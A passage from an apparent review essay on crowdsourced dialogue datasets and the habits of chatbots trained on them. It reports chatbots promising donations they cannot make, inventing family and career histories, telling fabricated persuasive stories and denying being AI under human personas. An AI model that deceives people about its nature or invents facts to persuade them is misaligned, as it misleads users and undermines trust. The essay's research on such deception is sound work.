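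### Guilt in the whole collection

Petrova and colleagues had three open language models label all 10,600 of the persuaders' messages using a finer set of 41 strategies. They used the labels from one model, Qwen3, for the main analysis. An expert who reviewed 100 of these labels agreed with 84.

Open threats, urgency and scarcity together made up about 0.2% of the messages. Guilt was more common but still rare, appearing in 129 messages across 104 conversations. In a typical one, the persuader said that children were dying of hunger every minute and asked, "Don't you want to help stop that?" In the conversations with guilt, 32.7% of persuadees donated, compared with 56.0% in the others. Of the 22 strategies common enough to test, only guilt was associated with significantly fewer donations.

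The three models disagreed about which messages expressed guilt. One found it in 35 conversations and another in 36, but all three agreed on only 16. The gap in donations was still about 23 percentage points with each model's labels.

Petrova and colleagues suggest that people resist when they feel their freedom of choice is under threat. The timing of the appeals points to another explanation, since persuaders who turn to guilt near the end have often just heard a refusal. When guilt first appeared early in the conversation, 45.9% of persuadees donated, compared with 34.3% when it first appeared in the middle and 15.6% when it first appeared late. Only the late figure differed significantly from conversations without guilt. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) includes an example of guilt following a refusal. The persuader describes the charity's work, ratings and history, and the persuadee is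 impressed but won't donate. The persuader then mentions children dying in Syria, and the persuadee explains that they choose their own charities.

Petrova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. When they adjusted for the persuadee's mood and interest, guilt was still associated with lower odds of donating (odds ratio 0.60, 95% interval 0.37 to 0.95). But they measured mood and interest over the whole conversation, so guilt could have changed both. To find out whether guilt makes people less likely to donate, researchers would have to randomly assign persuaders to use it or not.

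A model that imitated these workers would use guilt in about 1% of its messages, mostly on people who were already reluctant. Training the model with a reward for donations would make it use guilt less if guilt reduces donations. If workers tended to use guilt after refusals and it had no effect on donations, the reward would on average not change how often the model uses it.

Reciprocity, which appeared in 72 conversations, had the clearest positive result. Persuadees donated in 72.2% of these conversations and 52.2% of the rest, though the difference was significant with only two of the three models. The paper's example is a persuader who offers to match the persuadee's donation. Wang and colleagues would call that self-modelling, so the tactic relies partly on promises that nobody has checked. Here too, the order of events may explain the result, since people tend to offer a matching donation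 once the other person has agreed to give.

### Chatbots that borrowed the workers' lives

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, built a chatbot called Jessie from the transcripts. It worked in three steps:

1. A classifier decided what the user was doing, such as agreeing to donate or asking about the charity.
2. A fixed agenda chose the next move. The appeals ran from credibility through emotion and logic to self-modelling, foot-in-the-door and finally a personal story.
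3. For each appeal, the program searched the workers' conversations for messages written in a similar context and sent one of the three best matches.

If a user kept declining to donate, Jessie would eventually send a promise to donate and a memory of giving to charity, both written by workers, though it had no money or memories. In the conversation printed in the paper, Jessie says what it would do "if I was raising my kids in Syria". Other researchers have since asked people which sentences of this sort a machine could truthfully say.

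The workers supplied these words, but the researchers decided when Jessie would use them and wrote a rule that Jessie should ask for a larger donation as soon as a user named an amount. In the printed conversation, the user went from $1 to $2. The researchers programmed this persistence, so Jessie did not learn it through imitation or reward.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue*, trained a language model called BART to write its own appeals. Each training example carried a code for the strategy that the next message should use, and the loss included a penalty for using a different one:

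L = L_c + α · [s(y) ≠ c]

L_c is the usual imitation loss, given the code c. A classifier s labels the strategy of the model's message y, and the bracket is 1 if that label differs from c and 0 if it matches. The weight α sets the size of the penalty. The model produced the planned strategy less than 30% of the time without the penalty and 62% of the time with it. The training thus made the model better at producing a promise or a personal story when the plan called for one, but the formula doesn't take into account whether the story is true.

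In conversations with students, the model wrote "I am going to donate a bit of my money to Save the Children." It also introduced a story about having "helped a child in need", set in "the first two months of the new year". The odd date may come from a casualty report like the one in the conversation printed by Wang and colleagues, where a persuader cites the number of Syrian children killed or injured in the first two months of 2018. The model may have joined part of such a report to the opening of a personal story. If so, it inherited both pieces from workers but combined them into a false story that none of them had told.

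Chen and colleagues compared this model with a larger system, RAP, which uses the model to make appeals and adds separate parts to answer questions and respond to the user's remarks. RAP takes its factual answers from the workers' conversations, so it could present a worker's mistake about how many countries the charity works in as fact. The 108 students who tried the chatbots rated the model alone 2.14 out of 5 for dishonesty and RAP 1.91, a difference that wasn't significant. The students were taking a course in language technology and may have expected a chatbot to talk this way.

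Not every system built for this task claims to have a personal life. In the sample conversation in *A Tailored Pre-Training Model for Task-Oriented Dialog Generation* (2020), the system discusses only the charity and the donation procedure, and the user gives $2.

Researchers mostly judged these chatbots by the donations they attracted. In *Alternating Recurrent Dialog Model with Large-scale Pre-trained Language Models* (2019), 14 people chatted repeatedly with two systems and gave an average of 0.807 to one and 0.538 to the other. The paper reports this as 27% more, but it's 50% more. *Refine and Imitate* (2020) used reward training to make a model less repetitive and more consistent, and also taught it to choose among possible replies the way people had. The version that relied on these human choices did best, with 72% of users donating and an average of $0.62. The workers' figures were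 lower, at 54% and $0.35, but different people were being asked. The model wasn't rewarded for donations, so the result can't show what a model would learn if it were rewarded according to the amount donated.

### Telling people they face a bot

Shi and colleagues tested the chatbot Jessie on 790 Mechanical Turk workers, of whom 45% donated. Half of the workers saw the name "Jessie" before every message and half saw "Jessie (bot)". The label made almost no difference to whether people thought they had been talking to a human. Afterwards, 36.1% of those who had seen it thought so, as did 34.3% of those who hadn't. Some who had seen the label said they thought Jessie was human because the replies were heartfelt. Many of those replies were sentences that people had written to one another.

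People who thought Jessie was human had about 55% higher odds of donating, and personal questions such as "Do you have kids?" worked better on them. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so a smooth conversation could have both made Jessie seem human and made the user more generous.

To isolate the effect of disclosure, Shi and colleagues dropped everyone whose belief about Jessie contradicted the name on the screen. Among the rest, the odds of donating were about 40% lower for people who saw the bot label. This compares the third of users without the label who thought Jessie was a person with the two-thirds of users with the label who accepted that it was a program. The two groups may have differed in how trusting they were to begin with, so the figure is weak evidence about disclosure itself. Across all 790 people, who were randomly assigned to see the label or not,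 the researchers found that the label did not affect donations.

In the same reduced group, people who thought Jessie was human were more likely to donate a different amount from the one they had promised. Shi and colleagues suggest that these people wanted to look generous in front of another person. If that's right, a chatbot that passes for human may increase promised donations more than actual ones.

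Wang and colleagues wrote that people should know when a machine is trying to persuade them, and a California law that took effect in July 2019 requires commercial bots to disclose that they are bots. A small label evidently isn't enough to make people aware of this when the program writes in the first person about having children.

### Stories from models without this training

By 2023, researchers could instruct a general language model to raise money without training it further on the transcripts. In the sample conversation in *Controllable Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Generation through Prompting* (2023), OpenAI's InstructGPT gives facts that sound correct about the charity's age and its work in Ukraine. It answers all of the user's questions, but the user doesn't find it persuasive.

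Such models can also make things up. *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval* (2024) describes PersuaBot, which checks a model's draft before sending it. In the paper's example, the draft tells of Maria, a girl who left school to support her family and went back thanks to Save the Children. PersuaBot finds no support for this story, so it searches for a real one and substitutes a moving account of two sisters, aged 10 and 16, injured by a landmine in Yemen. The model made up Maria's story without imitating these workers or being rewarded for donations.

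Generated text has also replaced human conversations as training data. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Persuading across Diverse Domains*, used GPT-4 to write some 76,000 persuasive conversations (the paper also gives 78,000) in 35 areas of daily life. GPT-4 sometimes replied that it was an AI assistant when asked to play a role, so they asked it to write a story about two people instead. They trained a smaller model on the results, then had it talk to a simulated user. GPT-4 judged which of two conversations was more persuasive, and they trained the smaller model to prefer the ones it chose. Nobody decided whether to give money during this training, and the comparison rewarded persuasion without a separate test of truth.

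Abdulhai and colleagues, who named one of their four deception tasks after PersuasionForGood, trained with a reward that penalised false beliefs in the listener. This reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other models trained to follow instructions.

### Professional fundraisers against a language model

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also used real donations to Save the Children, to compare Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers came from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, and they earned £140 an hour for chatting with strangers online. After the conversation, each persuadee could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

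People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence between the two is more precise, with a 95% interval from 11.3 to 18.1. When the researchers offered people a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

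Hackenburg and colleagues instructed Claude, without training it on fundraising conversations for this test, to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, much like the logical appeals of 2019. Persuadees still rated it above the canvassers on all seven tactics the study asked about, including stirring emotions and building from small commitments to larger ones. These ratings are impressions, and people who feel convinced may rate everything highly. The study didn't tell people whether their partner was human.

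The same researchers' experiments on political opinions suggest why AI had the advantage. Models wrote 294 words a message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while elite debaters wrote 54 words a message. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models made about 12 claims and did no better than coached debaters. Across the groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for only 75%. People hardly noticed false claims, as the share of a partner's claims that were false had a correlation of just 0.05 with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

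Donations may work differently, since earlier research found that dense information was less effective at getting people to act. But in politics at least, the models relied on dense information, which they could not have learned from the workers in PersuasionForGood. Those workers averaged 23 words a message when persuading, and a model that imitated them closely would write messages that short.

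The collection is also probably too small to explain current models' skill at persuasion. It holds about 410,000 words. In a training set of ten trillion words, that would be about one word in 25 million, and the rest would include many charity appeals, sermons and sales letters. Small collections probably mattered more to the chatbots of 2019 to 2022, which took whole sentences from them or used them to learn when to use each strategy. To measure what the transcripts add now, researchers could train two copies of a current model, one with PersuasionForGood and one without, and compare the donations each obtains and the false claims each makes about itself.

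They could also use the collection to measure how often people themselves resort to guilt or empty promises when money is at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues have published only 24 conversations. They withhold the rest because many contain personal data and because transcripts labelled with their effects could be used to train more persuasive models. Outsiders therefore can't count how often Claude or the canvassers promised to donate themselves, as they can for the 2018 workers.

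## PersonaChat: small talk between strangers, and models that claim a human life

Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, collected the PersonaChat conversations to give chatbots a consistent personality. Workers talked about their children and pets because the task gave them a character to play. Unlike the persuaders in PersuasionForGood, some of whom told family stories to get donations, they gained nothing from being believed. Models that imitated these conversations claimed to have dogs, jobs and marriages, although nobody had rewarded the models for deceiving anyone.

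### Writing a character and playing it

Zhang and colleagues ran the collection on Mechanical Turk in three stages:

1. Workers wrote 1,155 personas, each a character description of at least five short sentences. The one example they saw described a vegetarian who likes swimming, has a favourite band and recently got a new job. The researchers told them not to use real personal information.
2. Other workers rewrote the personas in different words, so that a model couldn't succeed just by matching vocabulary. "I like basketball" could become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan".
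3. The software paired workers at random, gave each a different persona and told them to chat naturally and find out about one another. In an early trial, workers talked too much about their own characters, so the researchers added an instruction to ask questions as well as answer them.

Messages could have at most 15 words, and the software rejected any that copied the persona. Each worker had to send at least six to eight messages and earned a bonus for good conversations. The collection has 10,907 conversations and 162,064 messages, or about 15 per conversation.

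In the conversation printed in the paper, one worker plays a skier who eats Cheetos, has been to Mexico four times this year and has a wife who "does not like me anymore". The other plays an artist with four children and says the family is about to watch Game of Thrones. The skier asks how old the children are and mentions having none "at the moment". The artist replies, "That just means you get to keep all the popcorn for yourself," and the skier writes, "And Cheetos at the moment!" They then move on to television and painting. They never discuss the unhappy marriage, which would probably be the main subject between friends.

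### From a contest to Blender

People found models trained on PersonaChat much more engaging than earlier models trained on film subtitles or Twitter. On a five-point scale, Zhang and colleagues' PersonaChat models scored between 3.1 and 3.9, while the earlier models scored between 1.8 and 2.2. When the chat partner was another worker, the score was 4.3. Personas didn't make the models more engaging. The highest-scoring model, which picked its replies from messages that workers had written, got 3.88 without a persona and 3.50 with one.

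Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, describe a contest based on the data at NeurIPS 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Twenty-three teams entered. Workers chatted briefly with each of the best models and rated how much they had enjoyed it from 1 to 4. The winner scored 3.11 and human partners scored 3.48. The prize was $20,000 to spend on Mechanical Turk. (The contest paper lists 17,878 training conversations, which is exactly twice the number in Zhang and colleagues' training set. It seems to count each conversation once for each speaker.)

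Facebook's chatbot Blender, released in April 2020, was a much larger model. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, trained it by imitation in two stages. It first learned from 1.5 billion comments on the discussion site Reddit. They then trained it on four smaller collections of workers' conversations:

- the ConvAI2 version of PersonaChat;
- Empathetic Dialogues, in which one worker describes an emotional situation and another listens;
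- Wizard of Wikipedia, in which one worker can consult the encyclopedia;
- Blended Skill Talk, about 5,000 chats that combine the other three styles. As *Can You Put it All Together* (2020) explains, each speaker in these chats started with two persona sentences from ConvAI2.

To test Blender, the researchers showed people two conversations side by side and asked "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" In comparisons with chats between two people, judges preferred the best version of Blender 49% of the time and a version trained only on Reddit 36%. To compare Blender with Google's chatbot Meena, the researchers also asked "Which speaker sounds more human?"

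### Mostly small talk

Roller and colleagues didn't believe their model had nearly matched people at conversation. Their test chats opened with "Hi!", were short and seldom went deep enough to expose the model's weaknesses. Doğruöz and Skantze (2022), in *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, argue that this is a general problem. Developers called such chatbots "open-domain" because they were supposed to discuss anything, but tested them almost entirely on small talk.

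To show this, Doğruöz and Skantze used a list of "speech events", or kinds of everyday conversation, such as gossip, conflict and asking a favour. The list comes from a 1996 study in which 48 students kept a diary of their conversations for a week. (Doğruöz and Skantze say there are 39 kinds but name 29.) Two annotators labelled 100 chats that Google had collected while testing Meena, 50 between a person and Meena and 50 between two people.

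Both annotators classed 44 of the 50 Meena chats and 49 of the 50 human chats as mainly small talk. Google had paired strangers and given them no topic or purpose, and Doğruöz and Skantze conclude that this arrangement produces small talk whoever takes part.

They labelled test chats, not PersonaChat. But PersonaChat's crowdworkers were also strangers, told to get to know each other, which steered them towards small talk. Zhang and colleagues recommend their data for "the beginning of conversations", and Dinan and colleagues describe the contest as a "meet-and-greet task" in which speakers quickly move from one shallow topic to the next.

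Doğruöz and Skantze also ran a small pilot. One tester attempted 16 kinds of conversation with both Blender and a person, varying which came first, and five judges compared each pair of transcripts. The judges favoured the person in nearly every comparison. On a scale where 3 means the person was definitely more coherent, the average was 2.2 for small talk, which Blender had been trained on, 3.0 for conflict and 1.0 for persuasion. These scores don't show that Blender was better at small talk than at other kinds of conversation, and with only one pair of transcripts for each kind, the differences may be chance.

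There are clearer signs that models picked up the habits of small talk. In one ConvAI2 chat, a volunteer mentioned a dog that had died. The bot said this was sad and, in the same message, asked "do you watch nhl hockey?" Roller and colleagues noticed that Blender also changed the subject often, which let it avoid saying anything detailed. They suggest it learned this from ConvAI2.

Some models asked far more questions than people did. Hugging Face's model, which came second in ConvAI2, began a reply with a word such as "what" or "how" 107 times in 100 conversations, compared with 12 times for people doing the same task. Blender used the phrase "Do you have" 110 times, compared with 6 in the same amount of human chat. It also used "Have any hobbies" 34 times, a phrase that never appeared in people's messages.

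Roller and colleagues link such repetition to how Blender chooses its replies. Blender searches for one of the most probable messages, and a stock question is probable at many points in a conversation. Low sampling temperature had the same effect on the Deal or No Deal models. The figures for Blender may overstate the amplification, because the human comparison chats came from Google's test, in which nobody had told people to ask questions. The ConvAI2 comparison is fairer, since the people and the model had the same instructions.

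### What strangers can't talk about

Two workers who have just met have no shared history, so they can't reminisce, catch up or make up after a quarrel. They also have little reason to quarrel, because nothing depends on the outcome and they will probably never speak again. Empathetic Dialogues adds conversations about personal troubles, but the listener is still a stranger.

This limits what a model could learn about manipulation from PersonaChat. People who have known each other for years can bring up old favours, threaten to end the friendship or exploit trust built up slowly. A pair of workers exchanging 15 messages about hobbies can do this only by inventing a past for their characters. If a model trained on such data uses these tactics, it probably learned them elsewhere.

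In *Beyond Goldfish Memory*, Xu, Szlam and Weston (2021) created Multi-Session Chat to supply some of the missing history. They had workers continue PersonaChat conversations for up to four more sessions. For each session, the software chose a gap of one to seven hours or one to seven days. They asked workers to chat "as if you were catching up since last time you two spoke".

The workers only pretended that time had passed between conversations. Keeping the same pair together for days was impractical, so a new worker could take over a character after reading a summary of what the two characters had told each other. Two workers playing characters who already knew each other may therefore never have talked before.

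All 4,000 training conversations have at least three sessions, and 1,001 of them have a fourth. Those with four sessions average 53 messages, more than three times the average in PersonaChat. The researchers kept the five-session conversations for testing.

Training on this material did make models better at using what their partners had told them. Workers chatted with several models in the fifth session of a conversation and marked which replies referred to earlier sessions. Blender brought up one of its partner's earlier topics in 14.5% of its replies. A model that was trained on the new data and also saved summaries of past sessions did so in 33.8%. Workers rated it 3.65 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.14 for Blender.

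The data mostly adds remembered facts. A character may recall that the other has a dog, but the two haven't lived through anything together, and the instructions asked for chitchat. Xu and colleagues found that giving a model the length of the gap barely helped it predict the next message. This may be because nothing had happened to the workers' characters in the meantime.

Researchers still test chatbots' memory on this collection. *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations* (2026) describes it as "authentic" interaction that mimics how people build relationships, though people wrote the messages as part of fictional relationships.

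### What a machine could truthfully say

Many sentences in the workers' conversations are ordinary for a person to say but would be false coming from a program. In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) measured how common such sentences are. They took 880 two-message excerpts, about 100 from each of nine sources, and attributed the reply in each to "Robot R". Some participants imagined R as a chatbot from 2027 and others as a friendly humanoid robot.

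Gros and colleagues kept only the 47% of surveys that passed their quality checks, which left data from 286 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers rated from 1 to 5 whether R could truthfully give the reply. The researchers counted a reply as possible if its mean and median ratings were both at least 3.

| Source | Who wrote the reply | Judged impossible for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat personas | Workers describing characters | About half |
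| Blender | The model | About a third |
| Blender 2, often asked whether it was human | The model | About a third |
| Multi-Session Chat | Workers playing characters | About 30% |
| Reddit | Commenters | About 20% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | The worker with access to the encyclopedia | 14% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | The listener | About 10% |
| PersuasionForGood | The persuader | About 10% |
| MultiWOZ (booking dialogues) | The worker playing the booking system | Almost none |

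Blender gave one of the lowest-rated replies when it answered the greeting "Hi!" by asking about siblings and adding, "I have an older sister, she's my best friend." In an excerpt from Multi-Session Chat, a worker says they got a job as a substitute teacher. When Blender 2, a later version, was told that someone wondered whether it was a human or a computer, it replied, "I think I'm a human."

Even a low rate matters over a whole conversation. If a model sends seven replies per conversation, each with an independent 10% chance of being impossible for a machine, 52% of its conversations (1 − 0.9⁷) will contain at least one such reply. At Blender's rate of about a third, 94% will. Real replies aren't independent, because a model that has mentioned a sister is likely to be asked about her, but a user who chatted with Blender for a few minutes would probably still have received at least one such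 reply.

The ratings are opinions about isolated replies, not checks of the facts. Each question received 4.3 ratings on average. Workers sometimes marked a reply down because it made no sense, and many gave no clear reason. The kind of machine they imagined made little difference. With booking dialogues excluded, the mean rating was 3.62 for the humanoid robot and 3.48 for the chatbot. There is still convincing evidence of a broad pattern in which workers write lines that fit the role they play, whether that is a booking system or a person.

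### Deception without a reward

When a PersonaChat worker typed "I have four that range in age from 10 to 21", the partner knew that the children belonged to a character, so the sentence wasn't deceptive. It becomes deceptive when a program sends it to someone who takes it as a fact about the speaker. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the workers who chatted with the models didn't know that they were talking to a program.

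Blender learned by imitation in both stages of training, with no reward for being believed. The researchers chose some of its settings by which version people found more engaging, and they compared finished models by how human they sounded. Both practices favour models that claim a human life, but they aren't the same as reward training. The claims were already likely because the people in the data made them.

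It's less clear whether Blender was imitating Reddit users or crowdworkers. It was trained on 1.5 billion Reddit comments before any workers' conversations, and raters for Gros and colleagues judged about 20% of the Reddit replies they tested to be impossible for a machine. The figure for Blender was about a third, closer to the 30% for Multi-Session Chat, whose first sessions come from PersonaChat. But with around 100 replies from each source, the 13-percentage-point gap between Blender and Reddit has a margin of error of about 12 points, even before allowing for disagreement among raters.

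If Blender had copied ConvAI2, Empathetic Dialogues and Wizard of Wikipedia in proportion to their size, about 19% of its replies would have been impossible for a machine, which is no higher than Reddit's share. The calculation is rough because it substitutes Multi-Session Chat for ConvAI2, leaves out Blended Skill Talk, and uses ratings for only one of the two roles in some collections. Blender's higher rate may reflect the test, in which a stranger's greeting called for the kind of introduction found in ConvAI2.

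The researchers also gave Blender a human character during the test, using two randomly chosen persona sentences per conversation, such as "My son plays on the local football team." Gros and colleagues found that about 45% of persona sentences were impossible for a machine. If the two sentences are independent, about 70% of the pairs (1 − 0.55²) contained at least one impossible sentence. Some of Blender's false claims therefore came from following its instructions.

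One of Zhang and colleagues' models learned to converse only from PersonaChat and had no persona in the printed test chat. It told a worker that it baked cakes at a local restaurant, then that it was a dancer. After saying that it was allergic to pets, it wrote, "I have a cat. she has been with me through three wives, haha." Imitating the workers was evidently enough to produce such claims, without Reddit data or an assigned persona.

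Models trained on public online conversations can also claim a human life. Blender tended to say that it had a dog too when its partner mentioned one, and Roller and colleagues saw the same tendency in chats with Meena, which Google had trained on social media conversations, not on PersonaChat.

The size of the Reddit data isn't enough to show how much each source contributed, because a small amount of later training can change how a model replies. Roller and colleagues had a small version of Blender continue ConvAI2 conversations, and used a program to flag offensive or otherwise unsafe replies. The program flagged 12.1% of the model's replies after training on Reddit alone and 1.6% after further training on workers' conversations. Nobody appears to have measured whether the further training also made the model more or less likely to claim to have a family.

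To make the comparison, researchers could simply take the Reddit-only and fully trained versions of Blender, give neither a persona, and have people rate the replies as Gros and colleagues did. A higher rate in the fully trained version would show that the workers' conversations added to the problem.

Gros and colleagues recommend that raters judge whether a reply is good for a chatbot to give, and that workers who play a system during data collection know the character is a machine. They also tested GPT-3 with a prompt that introduced it as an AI assistant. About 17% of its replies (90% interval: 8 to 25%) were still judged impossible for a machine. The researchers had chosen human messages likely to draw out such replies, so the figure can't be compared directly with Blender's.

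### Human experiences in newer assistants

Newer assistants usually identify themselves as AI unless they are given another role, but they can still speak as if they had lived a human life. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested four assistants from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model played the user in 960 conversations with each assistant, opening with questions such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" Other models labelled the replies for 13 human-like behaviours, and the researchers counted first-person pronouns as a fourteenth.

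In one example, the simulated user described feeling anxious at parties, and the assistant answered, "For me, I've found it helpful to take some deep breaths". The only two of the 14 behaviours that appeared in more than half of every assistant's messages were validating the user's feelings and using words such as "I", and neither requires a false biography. Human-like behaviour was more frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching than in those about careers or planning. Most of the behaviours usually first appeared after the opening reply, so a test that stops after one question would miss much of what the assistants do.

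*A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) collects odder examples from news articles and social media. Meta's assistant offered someone an air conditioner "that I never ended up using", and Google's Gemini claimed to have conscious experiences when eating pizza. These examples show that the problem persisted after Blender, but not how often it occurs. *Not What, But How* (2026) includes personal history and personal relationships in a checklist for auditing replies, which could be used to count such claims.

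Models acknowledge being AI much less often when they are assigned a human character, which may also have affected Blender. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 openly available models four questions about their expertise, including how they had acquired their knowledge. With no persona, or when told that they were AI assistants, the models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of replies. When they were told to act as a neurosurgeon, financial adviser, musician or business owner, the average fell to 36.2%.

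The neurosurgeon prompt gave the models 25 years of experience, and only 3.8% of replies to the opening question acknowledged being AI. One model described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. The other replies that didn't mention AI didn't necessarily invent a career, because Diep counted acknowledgements, not false claims. Diep's questions also didn't ask directly whether the speaker was an AI. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), three commercial models told to keep up a human persona never admitted to being AI, even when asked directly.

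These results can't show how much PersonaChat influenced current models. A model could easily assemble a neurosurgeon's career from biographies on the web, and the prompt supplied the outline. But like Blender, these models could produce false life stories even though the test didn't reward them for being believed.

A better-worded prompt can prevent many of these false claims. Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon prompt, and the share of replies that acknowledged being AI rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. "Always prioritize honesty" raised it only to 26.2%. Telling the models that they were "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered it to 12.4%, perhaps because the wording implied that they should stay in character. With the instruction about their true nature, one model acknowledged being AI 89.5 percentage points more often, but another did so 8 points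 less often.

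## Wizard of Wikipedia: unsupported statements in the data and in the models

A PersonaChat worker had a few sentences about a character and had to make up the rest. In Wizard of Wikipedia, another Facebook collection, one worker in each pair could draw on Wikipedia articles and marked the sentence each message was based on. This let other researchers check how closely the workers kept to those sentences, and whether models trained on the conversations strayed further from them.

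### An expert with an encyclopedia

Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018), in *Wizard of Wikipedia*, collected 22,311 conversations on 1,365 topics, from bowling to Gouda cheese. They found the topics by matching the interests of PersonaChat characters to Wikipedia articles. One worker, the "apprentice", played a curious learner. The other, the "wizard", played a knowledgeable partner and went through three steps for each reply:

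1. A search program showed the wizard passages related to the topic and the latest messages, about 61 sentences in all. The apprentice couldn't see them.
2. The wizard clicked on the one sentence most relevant to the reply, or on "no sentence used", which happened 6.2% of the time.
3. The wizard wrote the reply.

The researchers told wizards not to parrot the sentence and to present what they knew "in a fun and engaging way, if possible". Apprentices, too, were told to keep the conversation fun. The instructions quoted in the paper don't tell wizards to leave out their own opinions and experiences, and an encyclopedia is little help with personal questions. In one conversation, an apprentice who works as a lifeguard asks how the wizard knows so much about the job. The wizard mentions having "been around beaches" and not being a strong swimmer. These details may well be true of the worker,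 but they aren't in the article on lifeguards.

Dinan and colleagues also had people rate how much they liked talking to each model, from 1 to 5. On topics that appeared in the training data, human partners scored 4.13, a model that picked its replies from messages workers had written scored 3.43, and one that wrote its own replies using Wikipedia scored 2.92. Word overlap with the topic's Wikipedia article was lowest for the human partners, at 11.1, and rose to 23.4 for the first model and 30.0 for the second. Replies from the better-liked model included "I have a kindle" and a claim that it made its togas out of bed sheets.

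### What the audit counted

To find out how often wizards went beyond their sentences, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, sorted replies into five categories:

- **Entailment:** the chosen sentence supports everything in the reply.
- **Hallucination:** the sentence doesn't support the reply.
- **Partial hallucination:** the sentence supports only part of the reply.
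- **Generic:** the reply has no factual content, as in "Sounds good".
- **Uncooperative:** the sentence supports the reply, but the reply is misleading or doesn't respond properly to the other speaker.

In the audit, "hallucination" means anything the source text doesn't support, including true statements, opinions and feelings. For example, one reply correctly says that Justin Timberlake is in the film *The Social Network*, but it counts as a hallucination because the passage given to the worker doesn't mention this. The audit's figures are therefore not rates of falsehood, and the researchers didn't measure how many of the unsupported statements were false.

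Dziri and colleagues also applied a strict standard, comparing each reply with only the sentence the wizard had clicked on. If a wizard combined two sentences from the screen, information from the second could be counted as unsupported. But the audit left out turns in which the wizard had chosen no sentence, where unsupported statements were probably even more common.

Two linguistics students judged 200 replies and found 19.7% wholly unsupported and 42.3% partly unsupported, or 62% in total. Four Mechanical Turk workers then judged 4,000 replies and found 74.4% wholly or partly unsupported. A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The workers may have applied the categories more strictly.

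About half of the unsupported material (50.9%) was personal disclosure, such as opinions, feelings and experiences. Much of the rest was additional facts, true or false. The linguists found similar totals in two other collections. In CMU-DoG, where workers discuss films, 66.5% of replies were wholly or partly unsupported, and in TopicalChat, which covers a range of subjects, 63.9% were. Some CMU-DoG workers had been asked to persuade their partner to watch the film, which gave them a reason to add their own enthusiasm.

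### Three models trained on the conversations

Dziri and colleagues next trained three models to imitate the wizards. GPT-2 is a general language model from 2019. DoHA, built on BART, processes the source text and the conversation separately. CTRL is a version of GPT-2 trained with labels that mark how objective each reply is and how closely it follows the source. In use, the labels steer it towards objective, well-supported replies. The same two linguists judged 200 replies from each model.

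| Who wrote the replies | Wholly or partly unsupported | Supported and cooperative | Supported but uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 62.0% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% |

GPT-2 amplified the workers' habit of making unsupported statements, much as models trained on other workers' dialogues have amplified gender bias. Of its replies, 66.0% were wholly unsupported, more than three times the workers' rate. The paper's text gives the increase in full hallucination as 19.2%, but that is the increase in total hallucination. When someone asked what it thought of cinematography, GPT-2 replied that it was studying the subject and had "been doing the art of photography for over 15 years now".

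The evidence for DoHA is weaker. Its rate was 6.5 points above the linguists' figure for the workers, a difference within the margin of error. It was also below the 74.4% that the Mechanical Turk judges found. On TopicalChat, however, DoHA reached 78.0%, well above the 63.9% for people.

CTRL made far fewer unsupported statements, but 42% of its replies were uncooperative. Most of these copied large parts of the source, sometimes all of it, whether or not the text fitted the conversation. Given the same question about cinematography, CTRL generated "You're right" followed by the encyclopedia's definition. It produced fewer replies that were both supported and cooperative than the workers did.

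### Why a model might go further than the workers

Dziri and colleagues propose four causes of amplification, but tested none of them separately:

- During training, the model always continues text that a person wrote. In use, it continues its own text, so one unsupported phrase can lead to another.
- Imitation training makes the model copy the bad replies in the data along with the good ones.
- The way the researchers sample words may lead the model away from the reply it considers most likely, which may be the correct one.
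- The models had already learned habits from internet text before they saw any of the workers' conversations.

Sampling could also have strengthened common habits, as the low temperature did in Deal or No Deal. The researchers used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.6, so the model chooses only among the most likely words that together reach a probability of 60%. If it gives "I" a probability of 0.65 as the first word of a personal remark, "I" passes the threshold alone and the model starts that reply with "I" every time, although real openings are more varied. All three models used the same setting, so it can't by itself explain why they differed so much.

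The role of earlier training on internet text is the hardest to judge, as it was with Blender. GPT-2 could have learned to claim a career in photography from people online, from the wizards or from both. The researchers didn't test GPT-2 without training on the wizards' conversations, or a model trained on those conversations alone, and they would have needed both tests to separate these sources.

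### Rewriting the wizards' replies

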